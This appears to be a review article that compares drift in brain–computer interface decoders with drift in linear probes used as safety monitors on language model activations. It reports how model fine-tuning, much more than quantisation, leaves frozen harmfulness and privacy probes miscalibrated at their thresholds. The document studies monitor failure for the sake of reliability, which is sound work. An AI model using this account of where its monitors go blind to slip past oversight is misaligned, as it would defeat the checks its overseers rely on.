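# Drift in brain decoders and in probes of AI activations

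## How linear decoders read brains and language models, and how they go out of date

A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a system that turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device, such as a cursor, prosthesis or typing program. Most non-surgical BCIs record the electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. A decoder, which is a trained function, then maps these signals to an intention or mental state. Decoders go out of date because a person's signals differ from day to day and even within a single sitting. A decoder that worked in one session often does poorly in the next, even with the same person, task and equipment. *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Cecotti, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of work on this problem.

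Researchers now build decoders for language models as well. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses these numbers to predict a property of the text, such as harmfulness or truth. With a threshold, a probe can monitor a deployed model and flag dangerous requests. Shire and Kim (2026) give the misuse probes in Google's Gemini as an example in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. But developers keep fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples), compressing it or replacing it with a new release, and the old probe may then misread the new activations. Drift is any change in the signal, or in its relation to what is being decoded, that causes a fixed decoder or probe to misread the signal.

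Brain decoders and AI probes have a common history. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the idea to brain-imaging studies of the early 2000s and report that several groups of machine-learning researchers took it up around 2016. Their definition of a probe fits both fields. A researcher records a system's activations in response to a set of stimuli, picks features that can be defined without reference to the system, and trains a supervised model to map the activations to the features. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats "decoder model" and "probe" as synonyms.

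Researchers in both fields have also learned that a successful decoder does not show that the system itself uses the information being decoded. Neuroscientists illustrate this with "decoding from the retina". A strong enough decoder could recover from the retina which object a person is looking at, but the retina does not recognise objects. This is not a problem for monitoring, which only requires a good prediction. It may still matter for drift, because there is no obvious reason for a feature that the system never uses to stay where the probe found it.

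### From an imagined movement to a command

In a motor-imagery BCI, the user steers the device by imagining movements. The sensorimotor cortex, the part of the brain that handles movement and touch, oscillates at about 8 to 14 cycles per second when idle. This rhythm weakens when the person moves a limb or imagines moving it. Each hand's area is on the opposite side of the head, so imagining a left-hand movement weakens the rhythm over the right motor area, and vice versa. Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues (2008) point out in *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis* that the rhythm also weakens when paralysed patients intend a movement. Users usually need practice to control the device. *Competing at the Cybathlon championship for people with disabilities*, an account of one competitor with tetraplegia, mentions training over days or weeks.

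Blankertz and colleagues shortened that practice by letting the machine do most of the learning. Each session began with calibration, in which they recorded labelled data to train the decoder. Following prompts on a screen, the subject imagined moving the left hand, the right hand or the right foot for 3.5 seconds at a time, 420 times in total, while 55 electrodes recorded the EEG. The software then fitted a decoder to the two movements it could best tell apart. In the feedback phase, the subject drove a cursor towards one side of the screen or the other.

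The decoder works in three steps. It filters the signal to the frequency band of the rhythm. It then applies a handful of spatial filters, weighted sums over the electrodes that each isolate one source of activity (the usual method for finding them is common spatial patterns, or CSP). Finally it takes the logarithm of each filtered signal's power, which gives a short vector x, often of six numbers, and computes

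score = w·x + b

where w·x means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, one weight per feature, and b is a constant, the bias. The sign of the score is the command. In the simplest case x₁ is the log power over the left motor area and x₂ the log power over the right, with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of zero. When the user imagines the left hand, x₂ falls, the score x₁ − x₂ turns positive and the cursor goes left. In the online system of Krauledat, Tangermann and colleagues (2008), in *Towards Zero Training for Brain-Computer Interfacing*, the computer repeats this calculation every 40 milliseconds on the latest second of EEG.

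Linear brain decoders work for most people. In one of the studies that Blankertz and colleagues summarise, 12 of 14 complete beginners controlled a cursor in their first session. In another study, an especially good subject spelled three German sentences, 135 characters in total, in half an hour.

### From an activation vector to a flag

A linear probe applies the same formula to a vector of model activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a typical probe for detecting harmful requests. Tsatsos runs a prompt through the model and records the residual stream, the running sum that the model passes from layer to layer, at one layer. Averaging it over the prompt's last eight tokens (word pieces) gives a vector x of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. Tsatsos then rescales each coordinate and fits w and b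 by logistic regression on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The two sets share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" (safe) and the same question about a person (unsafe). The probe flags a new prompt if its score, w·x + b, is above a threshold. The default threshold is zero, where the regression puts the probability of "unsafe" at one half.

Fitting a probe to different labels makes it measure something different. *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits nearly the same formula to transcripts with and without falsehoods to get a score for falsehood.

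A frozen probe keeps the same weights and threshold while the model or its input changes. Activations can move in several thousand directions, but the probe's score depends only on the component of the activation x along the weight vector w, so movement at right angles to w doesn't change the score. Tsatsos found that later versions of four base models had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes still ranked the training benchmark's prompts almost as well as before.

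### Ranking and threshold

In this example, a probe scores five benign and five harmful prompts and flags any that score zero or higher. The table gives the scores before and after a change to the model that adds 1.2 to each.

| | Scores before | Flagged | Scores after | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | −2.0, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5, 0.4 | 1 of 5 | −0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 1.6 | 3 of 5 |
| Harmful | −0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.8, 2.5 | 4 of 5 | 1.0, 1.8, 2.3, 3.0, 3.7 | 5 of 5 |

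The false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts that the probe flags, rises from 20% before the change to 60% after it. The true-positive rate, the share of harmful prompts that it flags, rises from 80% to 100%. The two rates at the threshold in use make up the operating point. People who monitor real traffic usually set the false-positive rate in advance, often at 1%, because nearly all requests are benign and each false alarm blocks or delays an innocent user.

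AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) defines it this way for probes that detect faulty tool calls. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the harmful prompt scores higher in 24 of the 25 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, so AUC is 0.96, and it stays 0.96 after the change. *proxymate* (2026) proves that AUC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, because the transformation keeps every pair in the same order and AUC depends only on that order.

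A probe can keep its AUC and still become useless at its threshold. Shire and Kim found that a frozen threshold's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after a model update, while AUC changed by less than 0.006. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a probe on a video-language model still ranked new examples fairly well but put almost all of them on the same side of its old threshold. Reports of how well probes hold up often give only AUC, which doesn't show how the probe performs at its threshold.

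### Four things that can change under w·x + b

The scores may shift together. If every vector moves by the same amount v, the score becomes w·(x + v) + b, which is the old score plus the constant w·v. This changes the operating point but not the ranking, and subtracting w·v from the bias corrects it completely. BCI researchers encountered this problem early. Blankertz and colleagues warn that the bias may need adjusting between calibration and feedback, because the user's mental state differs and so does the brain activity unrelated to the task. The logarithm in a BCI decoder can also produce such shifts. If the signal at every electrode doubles in size, its power quadruples and each feature rises by log 4. This shifts the score unless the decoder's weights sum to zero, as in the left-minus-right example.

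A second possibility is that the coordinates of x rotate or stretch. Each vector x becomes Ax for some matrix A, and the frozen decoder computes w·Ax + b, using a mixture of the old coordinates that it wasn't trained on. Slightly displacing an electrode cap has roughly this effect on the signals, because every electrode picks up a blend of sources. Blankertz and colleagues cite a simulation in which only half of an electrode's signal came from within three centimetres. Further training can do the same to a language model's activations. Tsatsos calculated the effect in an idealised case with two equally round, bell-shaped clouds of vectors and an angle θ between the old direction and the new one. The frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which lowers an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. If A has an inverse, no information is lost and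 multiplying the new vectors by that inverse restores every score exactly, but A is difficult to find.

A decoder can also get worse because a component unrelated to the task grows. The visual cortex has an idle rhythm that is far stronger than the motor rhythm and in much the same frequency band, and blinks and muscle movements can produce signals large enough to hide both. In a recording that Blankertz and colleagues show, the raw signal from the electrode near the motor area had one clear peak, at 9 cycles per second. That peak came from the visual cortex and hardly differed between left-hand and right-hand trials. The counterpart in a language model might be alarming vocabulary in a harmless request. If w gives such a component any weight, the scores of both classes spread out and overlap more as it grows. Suppose the two classes have bell-shaped scores with means two units apart and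 a standard deviation of one unit, which gives an AUC of 0.92. Adding an independent disturbance with the same standard deviation lowers the AUC to 0.84. Moving the threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other, so the decoder needs a different w that gives the disturbance less weight.

The last case is a change in the relation between x and the label. A real movement weakens the motor rhythm just as an imagined one does, so a user who absent-mindedly moves the right hand may produce the vector that was labelled "go right" during calibration, but without intending a command. For a probe, suppose a chemistry laboratory licenses a model whose monitor was trained to flag questions about toxic compounds. The questions and activations are the same as before, but the correct label for them has changed. Correcting this kind of drift requires new labels or some other knowledge of the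 new rule.

A change in the proportion of harmful requests does not belong on this list, because it does not change either rate or AUC if the requests within each class are of the same kind as before. Each rate is a share within one class, and AUC compares one example from each class. The change does affect the share of flags that are justified.

### How much of this is covariate shift

BCI researchers often describe drift as covariate shift, a statistical term for when P(x) changes between training and use while P(y|x) stays fixed. Here P(x) is how often each vector occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of label y given the vector x. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied the idea to BCIs and wrote that drift between sessions "could be regarded as" an example. Cecotti and colleagues are less cautious and call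 covariate shift the common cause of lost performance. *Transfer Learning for EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) treats it as a simpler special case of a problem in which P(y|x) may also change.

The strict definition covers fewer cases than that usage suggests. It fits the growing unrelated component as long as that component has its own direction in x, because any given vector still has the same correct label and only the frequency of the vectors has changed. It fits a common shift of the scores only when the vectors move along a direction that never had any bearing on the label but that the decoder had given some weight anyway. Extra visual activity caused by a moving cursor could well be an example. But if a model update moves benign vectors into the region where harmful ones used to lie, the same vector now has a different correct label, so P(y|x) has changed.

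A rotation of the features generally isn't covariate shift either, because it changes the relation between x and the label, which covariate shift requires to stay the same. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) uses a separate term, subspace mapping, for cases where an unknown change of coordinates has altered the features, as when the same object is seen from another angle. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies a change in the relation between x and the label as concept shift.

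The standard correction for covariate shift does not suit the other kinds of drift. Sugiyama and colleagues refitted the decoder on the old labelled trials, giving more weight to those that resembled the new session. This requires no new labels. They tested it on 14 data sets from five people, with the strength of the weighting chosen automatically. The error fell in five data sets, rose in one and stayed the same in eight. The largest drop, from 22.5% to 17.5%, came on a test set of 30 trials. Some of the sessions had probably drifted little, but the modest gains also fit the view that covariate shift is only part of the problem. Reweighting the old trials does not undo a rotation, which requires mapping the new data back into the old coordinates.

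Which of these changes happen to probes when the model or its input changes, and do the remedies researchers found for brain decoders work on probes?

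## Why brain decoders fail from one session, person or task to the next

Calibrating a motor-imagery BCI usually takes 10 to 30 minutes, while the user repeats the same few imagined movements in monotonous conditions. Afterwards, the decoder has to keep working when the user gets tired, swallows, yawns, loses interest or reacts to mistakes. In *Invariant Common Spatial Patterns* (2007), Blankertz, Kawanabe and colleagues point out that such a short recording cannot contain all of this variation. The signals also change between sessions, because the electrodes have to be fitted again, and between users, because their brains differ.

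### Electrodes, drowsiness and muscles

An electrode cap never sits in exactly the same place twice, and the contact between skin and electrode also varies. Even a small shift of the cap changes the mix of sources that every electrode picks up. *Noninvasive Electroencephalogram Based Control of a Robotic Arm for Reach and Grasp Tasks*, which reports an experiment that ran for two to four months, lists such shifts, mental state and the time of day among the reasons why a user's performance varies from day to day.

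It is hard to measure how much accuracy is lost by refitting the EEG cap between sessions. *Decoding real-world visual scenes from alpha and gamma band flicker evoked oscillations* (2026) used EEG to decode which of two scenes a person was looking at. Median accuracy was 93.4% within a single day and 81.7% across days. The loss of 11.7 percentage points includes the effects of refitting the cap, sleep, mood and anything else that differed between the days. Taking the cap off and putting it back on within one sitting would come closer to isolating the effect of refitting.

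Drowsiness and inattention affect decoders mainly through the alpha rhythm, the idle rhythm of the visual cortex, whose strength depends on attention, fatigue and how much the person has to look at. Blankertz and colleagues tested how much extra alpha a decoder can tolerate by extracting alpha activity from a recording with the eyes closed and adding it in growing amounts to motor-imagery test data. A standard CSP decoder made 10.7% errors on the original data, 11.4% with the alpha activity added at half strength, 12.9% at full strength and 37.9% at double strength. Guessing would give 50%. The errors probably rose because one of the decoder's spatial filters also picked up activity from the back of the head. Since the disturbance was artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often real users get that drowsy.

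EEG researchers call the signals from muscles and eyes artefacts. Frølich, Winkler and colleagues (2015) sorted the components of EEG recordings from 80 people into brain activity and five classes of artefact, and examined how each class affected a CSP decoder. With all 119 electrodes, muscle artefacts made the decoder worse but eye artefacts did not. With 48 electrodes over the centre of the head, artefacts of any kind had little influence. This is probably because the outer electrodes are closest to the jaw, face and neck muscles, and because the frequency filter removes most of the signal from blinks, which is large but slow.

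Artefacts can also make a decoder look better than it is. If a user tenses the jaw slightly whenever the cue points left, the decoder may learn to detect the jaw tension instead of brain activity. It will then score well until the habit stops, and it would be useless to a paralysed user.

### From calibration to live feedback

During calibration, the user follows cues and gets no feedback. When the decoder is in use, the user watches a cursor move, tries to correct it and is pleased or annoyed by the result. Blankertz and colleagues tried to induce such changes in four people.

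The researchers made two of the recordings with the same mental task but different visual cues. Every few seconds, the subjects saw a cue to imagine moving their left hand, right hand or foot. In the first recording, the cue was a letter (L, R or F) at the centre of the screen. In the second, it was a small diamond that moved randomly around the screen, with its left, right or bottom corner filled in. The subjects' eyes followed the diamond, but its path was unrelated to the movement they had to imagine.

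For a third recording, the subjects received sham feedback. The researchers told them that they could control a cursor and should find out how, for example with their eyes or muscles, but without moving their arms, hands, legs or feet. The cursor actually followed a fixed program. It moved randomly at first, then alternated between periods of growing success and periods at chance level. The researchers wanted the subjects to try many different things and to experience different moods, from satisfaction to anger.

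The researchers then compared the strength of the alpha rhythm across the scalp. Alpha was stronger at the back of the head with letters than with the moving diamond, because letters demand less visual processing. They expressed the difference as r², the share of the variation in alpha power that goes with the type of recording. Their scalp map for this comparison runs up to about 0.3. Sham feedback had a larger effect, with alpha weaker over the top of the head and just behind it than in the diamond recording, and that map runs up to about 0.5.

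The first comparison is easier to interpret because only the cue had changed. It shows that a different picture on the screen is enough to alter the background activity from which the decoder has to pick out the motor rhythm. The second is closer to real use but mixes several causes, because the subjects were no longer imagining movements on cue. Its location is more worrying for a decoder, though, because the affected area adjoins the motor cortex, and a spatial filter aimed at the motor rhythm will have trouble keeping this alpha activity out.

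Feedback can also make brain signals easier to decode. Natraj, Seko and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold*, studied two paralysed men, each with a grid of 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain. On each of ten days, the first man began by imagining seven movements on cue without feedback, including movements of the right thumb, the head and the tongue. The researchers trained a decoder on these trials, and he then imagined the movements again while an arrow on a screen showed the decoder's output. They retrained the decoder on the feedback trials and repeated the exercise. Average accuracy rose from 68% without feedback to 80% with the first decoder and 86% with the second, compared with 14% for guessing.

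Part of that rise comes from the procedure. With feedback, a trial continued until the arrow had held its direction or five seconds had passed, so the man could correct himself. The brain signals are better evidence of the effect of feedback. In both men, the activity for each movement varied about a quarter as much with feedback as without it, while the distance between the average patterns of different movements grew by a factor of only 1.65 with feedback. The maps of which electrodes were active hardly changed. The men seem to have produced the same patterns more consistently once they could see the result. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of BCIs for speech, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) add that changing the type, delay or accuracy of the feedback can change the brain's activity even when the task stays the same.

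Users also improve with practice. Yang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-day and high-quality EEG dataset for motor imagery brain-computer interface*, recorded 51 beginners on three days as they imagined grasping with the left or right hand. They trained a new decoder for each session, and average accuracy rose from 81.8% on the first day to 86.6% and then 88.9%, though a few people did poorly in the third session. These figures suggest that a beginner's signals are still changing after the first calibration, but they do not measure drift, since each session had its own decoder.

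### What a new session or a new person costs

*Cross-variability decoding for motor imagery EEG signals* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 studies of decoders that have to work across sessions or people. Many of the studies used the same public benchmark, in which nine people each took part in two sessions and imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. Guessing among the four movements gives 25% accuracy. For three neural-network decoders, the review lists results both for a new session with the same person and for a person not in the training data.

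| Decoder | New session, same person | New person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EISATC-Fusion | 84.6% | 67.4% | 17.2 points |
| MSTFNet | 83.6% | 66.3% | 17.3 points |
| FRCN | 79.4% | 63.7% | 15.7 points |

Accuracy therefore falls about 16 or 17 points more with a new person than with a new session. The review also lists a fourth decoder, SAN, at 77.15% in both settings, but the identical figures may be a copying error.

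Wang and colleagues warn against using their tables to rank studies, because the studies filtered the signals, divided the data and used the new person's recordings in different ways. Comparing each decoder only with itself avoids some of these problems, but the published figures could still be too high. In 13 of the 80 studies, the researchers did not make clear whether they had separated training and test data by person or session, and in 54 they did not clearly describe how they had used calibration data from the new person or session. The decoders were also designed to cope with changes of person or session, so an ordinary decoder would probably lose more performance.

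People differ in the frequency at which their motor rhythm is strongest and in where it appears on the scalp, so a decoder tuned to one person may miss another's rhythm. *Noninvasive Intelligent Brain‐Metasurface System for Real‐Time Electromagnetic Wave Manipulation* (2026) gives these differences as the first reason for its modest results with new users. For each of five people, a decoder trained on the other four distinguished left from right with 68% to 74% accuracy.

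For some people, drift is a secondary problem because decoding is inaccurate even within a single session. In *An EEG dataset for handwriting imagery decoding of Chinese character strokes* (2026), 21 people imagined writing one of five strokes. Average accuracy across sessions was 63%, where guessing would give 20%. One of the best participants dropped only from 86.5% within a session to 82% across sessions, while the weakest participants stayed at 40% or below. Accuracy within a session was closely correlated with accuracy across sessions (r = 0.83).

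### Single neurons that change what they respond to

Surgeons can place electrodes on or inside the brain, which removes the need for a cap and avoids most muscle artefacts. Microelectrode arrays reach into the cortex and record single neurons, while surface grids record the summed activity of many thousands. But *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) reports that microelectrode arrays often need frequent recalibration. Nearly all reports on such arrays in humans cover only one or two people, as Hahn (2025) points out, so it remains unclear how stable the recordings usually are from day to day.

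One possible reason for the instability is representational drift. Over days or weeks, neurons can change what they respond to even though the animal perceives and behaves as before. The Transmitter's article *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain* describes a mouse experiment led by the neuroscientist Andrew Fink. Electrodes recorded from the piriform cortex, an area that processes smell, while the mice sniffed the same odours over 32 days. The combined activity of the recorded cells revealed which odour a mouse was smelling, but the cells that responded to each odour changed. A decoder with a fixed weight for each cell would therefore become less accurate over time.

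Later recordings are much larger. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical areas over 47 days while mice ran through a figure-eight maze. They studied changes in spatial tuning, which is how a neuron's activity depends on the animal's location.

Only some drift harms a linear decoder. In the posterior parietal cortex of mice, an area involved in navigation, much of the drift follows a pattern that leaves the information easy to recover. But some of the drift lies along directions that a fixed decoder depends on, so its readings get steadily worse.

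The amount of drift depends on the brain area. According to The Transmitter, it is large in the hippocampus and the posterior parietal cortex and smaller in areas for hearing, sight and touch. Neurons in the motor cortex of rats stayed stable over long periods in a 2022 study, and neurons that respond to faces in monkeys kept their responses for up to a year. Stability in the motor cortex should help motor BCIs. Because drift varies by area, results from one area, such as the piriform cortex, don't reliably predict how long a decoder will last in another.

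### Imagined movements that keep their relations but change their location

Natraj and colleagues found a simpler form of drift in the grid recordings of the two paralysed men. They took the trials without feedback and compressed the signals into a few numbers with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. From these numbers they could tell which day a sample came from for 91% of the first man's samples, which covered ten days, and 87% of the second man's, which covered five. When they subtracted each day's average from that day's samples, accuracy fell to 10.9% and 20.2%, almost exactly what guessing would give. The days therefore differed mainly in their averages.

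The imagined movements kept their relations to one another within the cloud. When the first man imagined movements without feedback, the average separation between them showed no significant trend over the ten days. The researchers also fitted a separate autoencoder to each day's data and compared the networks layer by layer. All five layers were significantly similar for every pair of days in the first man and for 83% of the pairs in the second.

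Neither of these measures would detect a rotation of the whole cloud, because rotating all the patterns together does not change the distances between movements or the centred kernel alignment, the score the researchers used to compare the networks. The electrode recordings give some evidence against a large rotation. For the right thumb, the average maps of activity across the grid on three randomly chosen days had a correlation of 0.88. So most of the drift looks like the common shift v from the previous section, which correcting the bias can undo.

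The stability did not extend to every task. The first man also watched a robotic arm move towards targets in different directions and imagined steering it, a less familiar task than moving a thumb. When the researchers compared the autoencoders for these steering commands between days, they found no significantly similar layer in 60% of the comparisons. But a decoder for the simple movements still worked when what the man saw changed. In single sessions, it reached 86% when the researchers switched the view of the virtual arm to an outside perspective, and 94% when they switched from a right-handed to a left-handed arrangement.

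A decoder trained on a single day has no data on where the cloud will be the next day. Natraj and colleagues therefore trained one on all ten of the first man's days and left it unchanged for four weeks, during which it averaged 87%. After one update, it averaged 81% over a second period of more than five weeks. The ten days had evidently covered much of the cloud's range, so the drift was probably not an unlimited random walk. The final version of the study is *Sampling representational plasticity of simple imagined movements across days enables long-term neuroprosthetic control* (2025).

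The same man later used a fixed decoder to grasp and move objects with a real robotic arm for nearly seven months. In one task, his success rate fell from 94% in the first month to 76% after that, and the time he needed rose from 69 to 95 seconds. Eight minutes of new calibration data brought the success rate to 100%. The university's press release, which Neuroscience News published as *AI-Powered Brain Implant Lets Paralyzed Man Control Robotic Arm*, says the device worked for seven months "without needing to be adjusted" and leaves out the decline. These long-term results come from only one person.

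Recordings from inside the brain also show lasting structure. In *Stability of motor representations after paralysis*, a woman with tetraplegia controlled a virtual hand by attempting to move her fingers, and the relations between the activity patterns for different fingers were consistent across sessions. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) followed two people for 1,106 and 871 days as they imagined reaching for targets. The team found lasting structure only after mathematically aligning the recordings from different days.

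### Changes in the recording and changes in the brain

With scalp EEG it is nearly impossible to tell whether the recording or the brain has changed, because both the cap's position and the user's state change between sessions. The distinction is easier to make with recordings of single neurons, but it was controversial there too. When several teams first reported representational drift, nearly two decades ago, many colleagues suspected that the electrodes had slipped and were recording different cells. According to The Transmitter, five of the roughly 100 neuroscientists at one meeting voted at the outset that drift was largely a measurement artefact or the result of weak analysis. By the end of the meeting, nobody held that view firmly.

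The shape of a neuron's electrical pulses tends to differ from cell to cell, so researchers can use it to check whether an electrode has slipped. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, followed these shapes in monkeys for up to 15 days. They show nine neurons, from a group of 41, that kept their preferred direction of arm movement over eight days. If the pulse shape stays the same, the electrode is probably still recording the same cell. But this check favours cells with stable recordings, and those cells may not be typical.

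Even when the same cells are recorded, the animal may behave slightly differently from one session to the next. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) examines gradual changes in where the eyes rest on a picture. The researchers masked images according to where the eyes had looked in each session and fed them to an artificial neural network that imitates the primate visual system. The network did not change, but its responses to the same scene differed more the further apart the sessions were. Small changes in behaviour are therefore enough to produce what looks like drift, though the simulation does not show how much of the drift in real brains arises this way.

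deLaittre approached the problem from the other side, by comparing only those reaching movements that were closely matched across five days. Under that condition, single neurons in the motor cortex encoded the details of paw, digit and head movements in a stable way. Some of the drift that other researchers have reported may thus be unnoticed variation in behaviour, at least in the motor cortex. The neuroscientist David Leopold has a more basic objection, which The Transmitter also reports. Brains constantly adapt, so there is little reason to expect fixed responses in the first place, and researchers who call every departure from them drift may be talking about quite different processes.

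The cause of the drift in the two paralysed men is still unknown. A surgically implanted grid does not move about like a cap, and each electrode sums the activity of so many neurons that changes in individual neurons' responses hardly matter. That may be why the grid recordings were so stable while single neurons elsewhere drift. Natraj and colleagues saw the shifts only between days, never within a session, and they suspect that processes in the brain alter its activity from one day to the next. Small daily differences in the electronics or in the tissue around the electrodes could also shift the average. So could a man imagining the same thumb movement a little differently from day to day. The researchers repeated precise instructions to prevent such differences, but they could not match the movements across days as deLaittre did, because imagined movements cannot be filmed.

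## What fine-tuning and quantisation do to a frozen probe

Drift is much easier to measure in a language model than in a brain. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so its operators know when an update might have put a probe out of date. They can also run the same prompts before and after the update, whereas a BCI user never imagines a movement in quite the same way twice.

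Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, while the original weights stay unchanged. This takes less compute than training all the weights. QLoRA trains such an adapter on top of a quantised model.

An adapter changes a layer's computation from Wx to Wx + BAx, where W is the layer's original weight matrix, and training changes only the two thin matrices A and B. If W is 3,584 by 3,584, it has 12.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 (the narrow side of A and B) has about 115,000. Prasanth (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, treats BAx as the adapter's contribution to the residual stream. If a probe with weight vector w reads the stream right after this addition, the adapter changes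 its score by w·BAx. One adapter of rank 16 can push activations in only 16 independent directions, and if these were all nearly orthogonal to w, the score would barely change. But developers usually put adapters in many layers, and each layer transforms what the earlier ones added, so small adapters can still make a probe perform much worse.

### Two models, four probes and twelve updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured this damage in two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained harmfulness probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and privacy probes to detect personal information. Refusal probes were trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, and high-stakes probes to separate important situations from trivial ones in prompts built from templates.

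Each probe used the residual stream at the last token of the prompt as its input. It had up to 1,000 labelled examples, 70% of them for training. Duan trained every probe at six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24), five times per layer, each time on a different 85% of the training data.

Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve updates to the models. Five were quantisation methods. Six came from three LoRA adapters, one each for following general instructions, refusing harmful requests and removing personal information from texts. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The twelfth update was a QLoRA adapter for safety. Three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample.

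In each of these 2,520 tests, Duan compared the probe's AUC on the same held-out prompts before and after the update. Duan counted a loss of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and an AUC below 0.70 after the update as an operational failure. All the probes started with an AUC of 0.75 or higher. Duan fixed these limits before the full run.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
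|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation with INT8 or NF4 (8 or 4 bits) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation with GPTQ or AWQ (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

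Quantisation rarely caused big drops (1.9% of its 840 tests), while fine-tuning caused them in roughly half. When Duan varied the threshold for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07, quantisation still caused them in under 7% of tests and every kind of fine-tuning in over 35%. Fine-tuning harmed probes at most depths, and QLoRA did the most harm in the middle layers.

Separate and merged adapters gave nearly identical results. Only three of 720 pairs showed a big drop with one but not the other. This is expected because merging, which adds BA to W, gives the same calculation apart from rounding. The damage therefore comes from what the adapter learned, regardless of how the operator attaches it.

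This agreement also means that the merged adapters add almost no independent evidence. The 1,680 fine-tuning tests come from only eight separately trained adapters, four per model, and neighbouring layers of one model tend to fail together. Duan's 95% confidence interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, is surely too narrow because it is calculated as if every test were independent. The gap between fine-tuning and quantisation is large enough to remain even with a wider interval. Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by no more than 0.024 between them.

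It is less clear that QLoRA is worse than ordinary LoRA. Duan trained only one QLoRA adapter, for safety, but the LoRA figures are averages over adapters trained for three purposes. The purpose matters, since the LoRA adapter trained for privacy hardly affected harmfulness probes. It would be fairer to compare QLoRA with the safety LoRA adapter alone.

### Why privacy probes suffered most

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
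|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates make the privacy probes look more robust to fine-tuning than they are, because they include the quantised models, which accounted for only 16 of the 768 big drops. After fine-tuning, more than 80% of the privacy probes had a big drop, compared with at most 12% of the refusal probes.

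Duan suggests two reasons why the privacy probes lost more than the refusal probes. Personal information is a narrow detail of a text, and the model may represent it along directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. One of the adapters also trained the models to handle such information differently. The privacy probes were also weaker to begin with, and the same rotation lowers a weaker probe's AUC more. If the scores are bell-shaped, a rotation of 30 degrees lowers an AUC of 0.848 to 0.813 but an AUC of 0.993 only to 0.983. This explains only part of the difference, because on the same assumption the median losses mean that the privacy probes lost about a third of the separation between the classes and the refusal probes less than a tenth.

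Duan concludes from the stability of the refusal probes that retraining a behaviour need not make the probe for it stale. But the labels record whether a prompt is safe, not whether the model refuses it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), which reuses this part of the benchmark, describes the labels as safe versus unsafe. There is little reason to expect safety training to blur that distinction, so the result provides little evidence about probes for the model's own behaviour.

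The losses were larger at the strict thresholds that monitors use. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful prompts that the median harmfulness probe caught fell by 10 percentage points after an update, although the probe's AUC fell by only 0.024. The 10-point drop assumes that the threshold was reset after the update.

Other tests of fine-tuned models have found much less damage to the ranking. Shire and Kim tested frozen probes for harmful prompts on 16 public model updates, and no probe met Duan's criteria for damage, even where its threshold failed. They report their main results at the layer they had selected for each probe, whereas Duan counts all six layers and includes the fragile privacy probes. A developer with a harmfulness probe at a well-chosen layer probably has better odds than Duan's 43%.

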